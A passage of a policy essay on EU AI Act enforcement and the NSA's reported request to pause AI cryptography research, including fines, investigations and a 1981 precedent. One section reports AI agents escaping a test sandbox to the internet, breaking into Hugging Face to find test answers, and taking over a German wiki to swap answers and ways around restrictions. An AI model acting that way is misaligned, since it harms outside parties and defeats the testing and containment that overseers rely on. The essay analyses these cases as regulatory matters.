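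These companies signed despite their objections because refusing would not have freed them from the Act. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same legal duties. It can choose its own way of meeting them, but has less assurance that the Commission will accept its approach. American companies that declined the White House's voluntary commitments did not face this risk.

### From a conversation to a fine

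The AI Office treats technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it can formally request information, demand access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. This escalation is close to the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

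The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can incur a fine by breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence, withholding or misstating information, or refusing access to a model. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion last year, the maximum would be €600 million.

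| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

As in the earlier worked example, even the maximum fine of €600 million may not deter a company that expects to escape notice. Losing the European market could cost more. If the developer with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban on selling there would cost it about €77 million a week, which would exceed the maximum fine after eight weeks.

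Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. It must also take into account promises made under the code, so a company should be able to earn some leniency. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no such chance to respond before the American export controls took effect.

Officials need specialists to use these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 of the office's 140-odd staff work in its AI safety unit, and that most of them have technical backgrounds. The EU was hiring 38 more people for the office in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

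Before August, though, the office could see the newest models only if companies volunteered access. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). A Commission spokesman told IAPP that once their powers began, officials would make sure they got access if they needed it. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The coming powers may have encouraged that offer, although Anthropic was also giving the model to other governments and companies.

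### The agents that got out

The first test of the new powers began on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how an AI agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions by the agent. In response, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins by Claude models mentioned earlier.

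An earlier case became public only in September. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging test answers and ways around their restrictions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some asked the developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Others covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had not joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October,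 the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

Both companies replied, but the Commission wanted more detail. Virkkunen told reporters that the office had asked both companies on 6 November how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

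On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said the questions about the break-ins came in October, so there may have been more than one round of questions. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

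An investigation could also cause political problems. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and most of the developers subject to the strictest rules are American. The Commission may therefore hesitate to impose its largest penalties even where the law clearly allows them.

### Whether research is exempt

The law is unclear here. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the disputed exemption: the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests when their agents got out, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the break-ins.

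A Commission official read the rules differently, accepting that they do not apply during testing but saying that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The exemption also does not cover tests under real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they had planned laboratory tests, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

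Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the break-ins might show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports this argument because its signatories agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law it is supposed to explain, so the argument is weaker if a court reads the exemption literally.

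The Commission may be able to avoid the question for some models. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not protect a company running new tests on a model it already sold. Virkkunen's question about which models were involved is therefore important. Apollo Research thinks the Act may also cover AI systems used only inside a company, but considers this less certain for general-purpose models.

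The answer also matters for theft, because a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. If the exemption covers that whole period, the company's legal duty to protect the weights may begin only at release. Until then, officials would have to rely on the code's promises and the company's own interest.

### Did the law lead companies to disclose more?

Commission officials said in July that both companies had told them about the break-ins before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). This is the best evidence that the law helped, because by then the Act's reporting duty had been in force for almost a year and the power to fine was days away.

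But the law probably did more to get the Commission details than to bring the incidents to light. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack from a victim that was able to trace thousands of actions. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that a competitor's example mattered. Both companies also told the public, although the code does not require them to publish incident reports.

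The German case could reveal more about whether the reporting duty works. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. If OpenAI filed it before the press coverage, that would suggest the duty was working. A later filing would suggest that the coverage prompted the report, unless OpenAI had only just learned what its agents had done.

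Virkkunen conceded in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture. She said one reason was that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A company cannot report what it does not know, but a fine for failing to report can give it a reason to monitor its agents better.

The planned investigations could also make companies less candid. Virkkunen has spoken of similar incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. If the Commission investigates only OpenAI and Anthropic, other companies may conclude that detailed disclosure attracts scrutiny. Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Developers could respond by making their systems safer or by describing the dangers less frankly.

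The code gives only modest protection to companies that report incidents. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not stop officials from using the report to impose a fine. The American law on reporting cyber incidents generally prohibits that use.

In Europe, however, hiding an incident can itself be an offence. In the earlier worked example, reporting a flaw cost the company 20 on average and staying silent cost it 10. A second fine of 100 for hiding the flaw, with the same 0.1 chance of detection, would raise the average cost of silence to 20, leaving the company no financial reason to prefer either. Officials would still have to detect more hidden flaws or promise leniency to make reporting the cheaper choice.

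Comparing what signatories and non-signatories publish about their security would not establish whether the code works. Wang and colleagues scored companies' published documents before the code existed. Meta, which did not sign, scored lower than OpenAI and Anthropic on protecting model weights, but so did IBM, which later signed. If Meta's documents are less detailed than OpenAI's today, the gap may predate the code.

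Signatories may also leave sensitive details out of the summaries they publish. Comparing each company's full reports to the AI Office from one year to the next would be a better test, but only the companies and the Commission can do that.

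## The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into breaking encryption. Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request, whereas the European Commission can back its requests with fines.

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so the shortage of experts that limits other agencies affects it less. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption emergency.

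### What the companies found

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Common systems depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the factors of a very large number. Quantum computers, which are still in development, could one day solve some of these problems. The standards agency NIST therefore finalised three replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024.

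On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. A software patch cannot remove these weaknesses, because the mathematics itself is at fault, so users will have to switch to a different system. NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. The companies did not name the affected systems.

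On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

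It is less clear how close the companies are to a working attack. VandeHei reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects websites and online banking. Both accounts can be true if the findings reduce the computing power an attack needs, but not nearly enough to make one practical.

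### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's account of the story, the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei separately reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause after private talks that began in the summer. He added that Google had also reported progress, though less than the other two companies.

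| What happened | How it is known |
|---|---|
| Both companies found weaknesses and told the government | Public statements by the companies and the agencies |
| They restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on disclosure | The companies' joint statement |
| The NSA asked for a pause and a small team | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI told its researchers in November to stop certain work | A press report based on an internal message |
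| Either company paused its research | Unknown |

The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies did not mention the request in their joint statement.

If the reports are right, the NSA sought voluntary cooperation, though after the June export controls the companies may have worried about refusing. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without announcing it, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

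### What the companies accepted

OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

The companies that signed the statement did not announce a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing, which is the natural reading. But testing a model before release is narrower than searching freely for new attacks, so a company could have stopped the search and still signed the statement honestly.

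OpenAI had already limited the search. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, as The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* first reported. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that the remaining work continued on a "need to know" basis, which resembles the small team the NSA reportedly wanted. Chen may have been responding to the agency, but he also warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", which would be reason enough to restrict the work.

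The companies' reports to the government are a good example of disclosure without an evident legal duty. Anthropic made its report while it was still fighting the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, over the company's blacklisting. But these disclosures were easier than reporting a jailbreak, because the weaknesses were in mathematics that everyone uses and neither company had to admit a fault in its own product. The request for a pause could make the next report harder, because a company now has reason to expect that officials will ask it to stop the work that produced the finding.

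The reports probably helped security more than the request to pause research did. Agencies and companies took several steps that did not require a pause. The NSA's advisory of 2 December told operators of national security systems to list the cryptography they depend on and require the new standards in purchases, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Eight large technology companies backed the agencies' call the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

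### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery very differently. On 28 July 2026, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a candidate to become one of NIST's post-quantum standards. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Finding the attack took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

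The attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that repairing the scheme would have left it too large or too slow to compete, and that its designers withdrew it the next day. Publishing the attack kept a weak design from becoming a standard, and it put nobody at risk because no system in use relied on HAWK.

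Publication also let outsiders check the result. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that an attack like this one is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results are harder to verify, such as the faster attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, that Anthropic published the same day. Even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right thing.

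Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In November, Anthropic showed drafts of its papers on the attack to outside cryptographers and the government, then published the papers on the 30th. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 cryptographers, judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

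Rumours of a much worse discovery had spread in the meantime. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, instead blames commentators who would not wait for the papers.

The weaknesses announced in December affect systems that people use today, which is a good reason to treat them differently. Secrecy also harms defenders less than usual, because the remedy is to adopt the new standards, which doesn't require knowing the details of the attack. The details would mainly help outsiders judge how urgent the change is. Without them, a bank deciding how much to spend this year has to trust the companies and the NSA.

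### Would a pause help?

One argument for a pause is that a finding can be stolen. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. A mathematical attack is much easier to steal than a model, because limits on outgoing data don't protect a proof that fits in an email.

Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so the later an attack is discovered, the fewer systems would be vulnerable to it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that foreign intelligence services are already storing encrypted data that they hope to read in future. Later upgrades cannot protect data that has already been copied, but delaying the discovery would keep it unreadable for longer, and some secrets lose their value with age.

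The best-known opponent of slowing the research is Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that companies should be careful about when they disclose a dangerous finding and welcomes coordination with security agencies, but she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that no country or handful of laboratories can keep mathematics to itself.

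Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. Such products mostly rely on lattices, so she has an interest in reassuring readers that lattices are safe. That interest also makes her case for continued research more credible, because further research could damage her own company's products.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), also argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptographic systems, because the world is choosing its new ones now. The case of HAWK supports this, since NIST might still be considering a broken scheme if Anthropic had stopped its research in the spring. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also wants companies to share their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort the companies spent. A pause would stop companies from producing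 that evidence.

Goldwasser's point about adversaries depends on how far behind they are. If Chinese laboratories would need another year to find the same weaknesses, an American pause could give defenders most of that year. If they are only weeks behind, a pause would gain defenders almost nothing, and American companies would learn less about what to replace. No public evidence shows how far behind they are. A pause would have to last years for every hospital and water utility to change its systems, and a rival would very probably catch up in that time.

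Confining the work to a small team is easier to justify than stopping it, because fewer people could leak or steal the findings and defenders would still learn which systems are weak. But the NSA reads foreign communications, so it benefits from weaknesses that nobody else knows about, and a team that coordinates closely with it would tell the agency about them first. The NSA urged everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, which suggests that it put defence first this time, but outsiders could not check whether it did so with the next finding.

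### The dispute of 1978 to 1981

The NSA had a similar dispute with university researchers almost fifty years earlier. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might violate arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own, but the inventors of RSA at MIT held back copies of their paper while lawyers considered the warning.

In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. Anyone who discussed an invention covered by such an order risked a fine or prison. Davida's university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

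The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. He began speaking publicly, which was unusual for a head of the agency, and asked academics for a dialogue, though he also wanted legal powers over cryptography research. In 1980, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included mathematicians, engineers, university leaders and the NSA's general counsel. Davida was a member, as was Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography.

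In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary review in which the NSA would invite researchers to send it their papers before publication. If the NSA wanted a change or a delay, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author would remain free to publish.

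Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would discourage research that private companies needed to protect their data, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Goldwasser made much the same argument in 2026. The threat of a law remained in January 1982, when Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists that they might face legislation if they did not accept voluntary review in other sensitive fields.

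Only some researchers sent the NSA their papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The review was still operating in 1989, at least eight years after it began, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. In the 1990s the main dispute moved to export controls on encryption software.

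The 1981 review restricted researchers less than the NSA's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic would, because it covered only publication and let the research continue. Its rules were also public, and authors who objected could appeal. Nobody has described a similar procedure for the 2026 request. The NSA and the companies could publish one without revealing any attacks, just as the study group published its rules while keeping the papers under review private.
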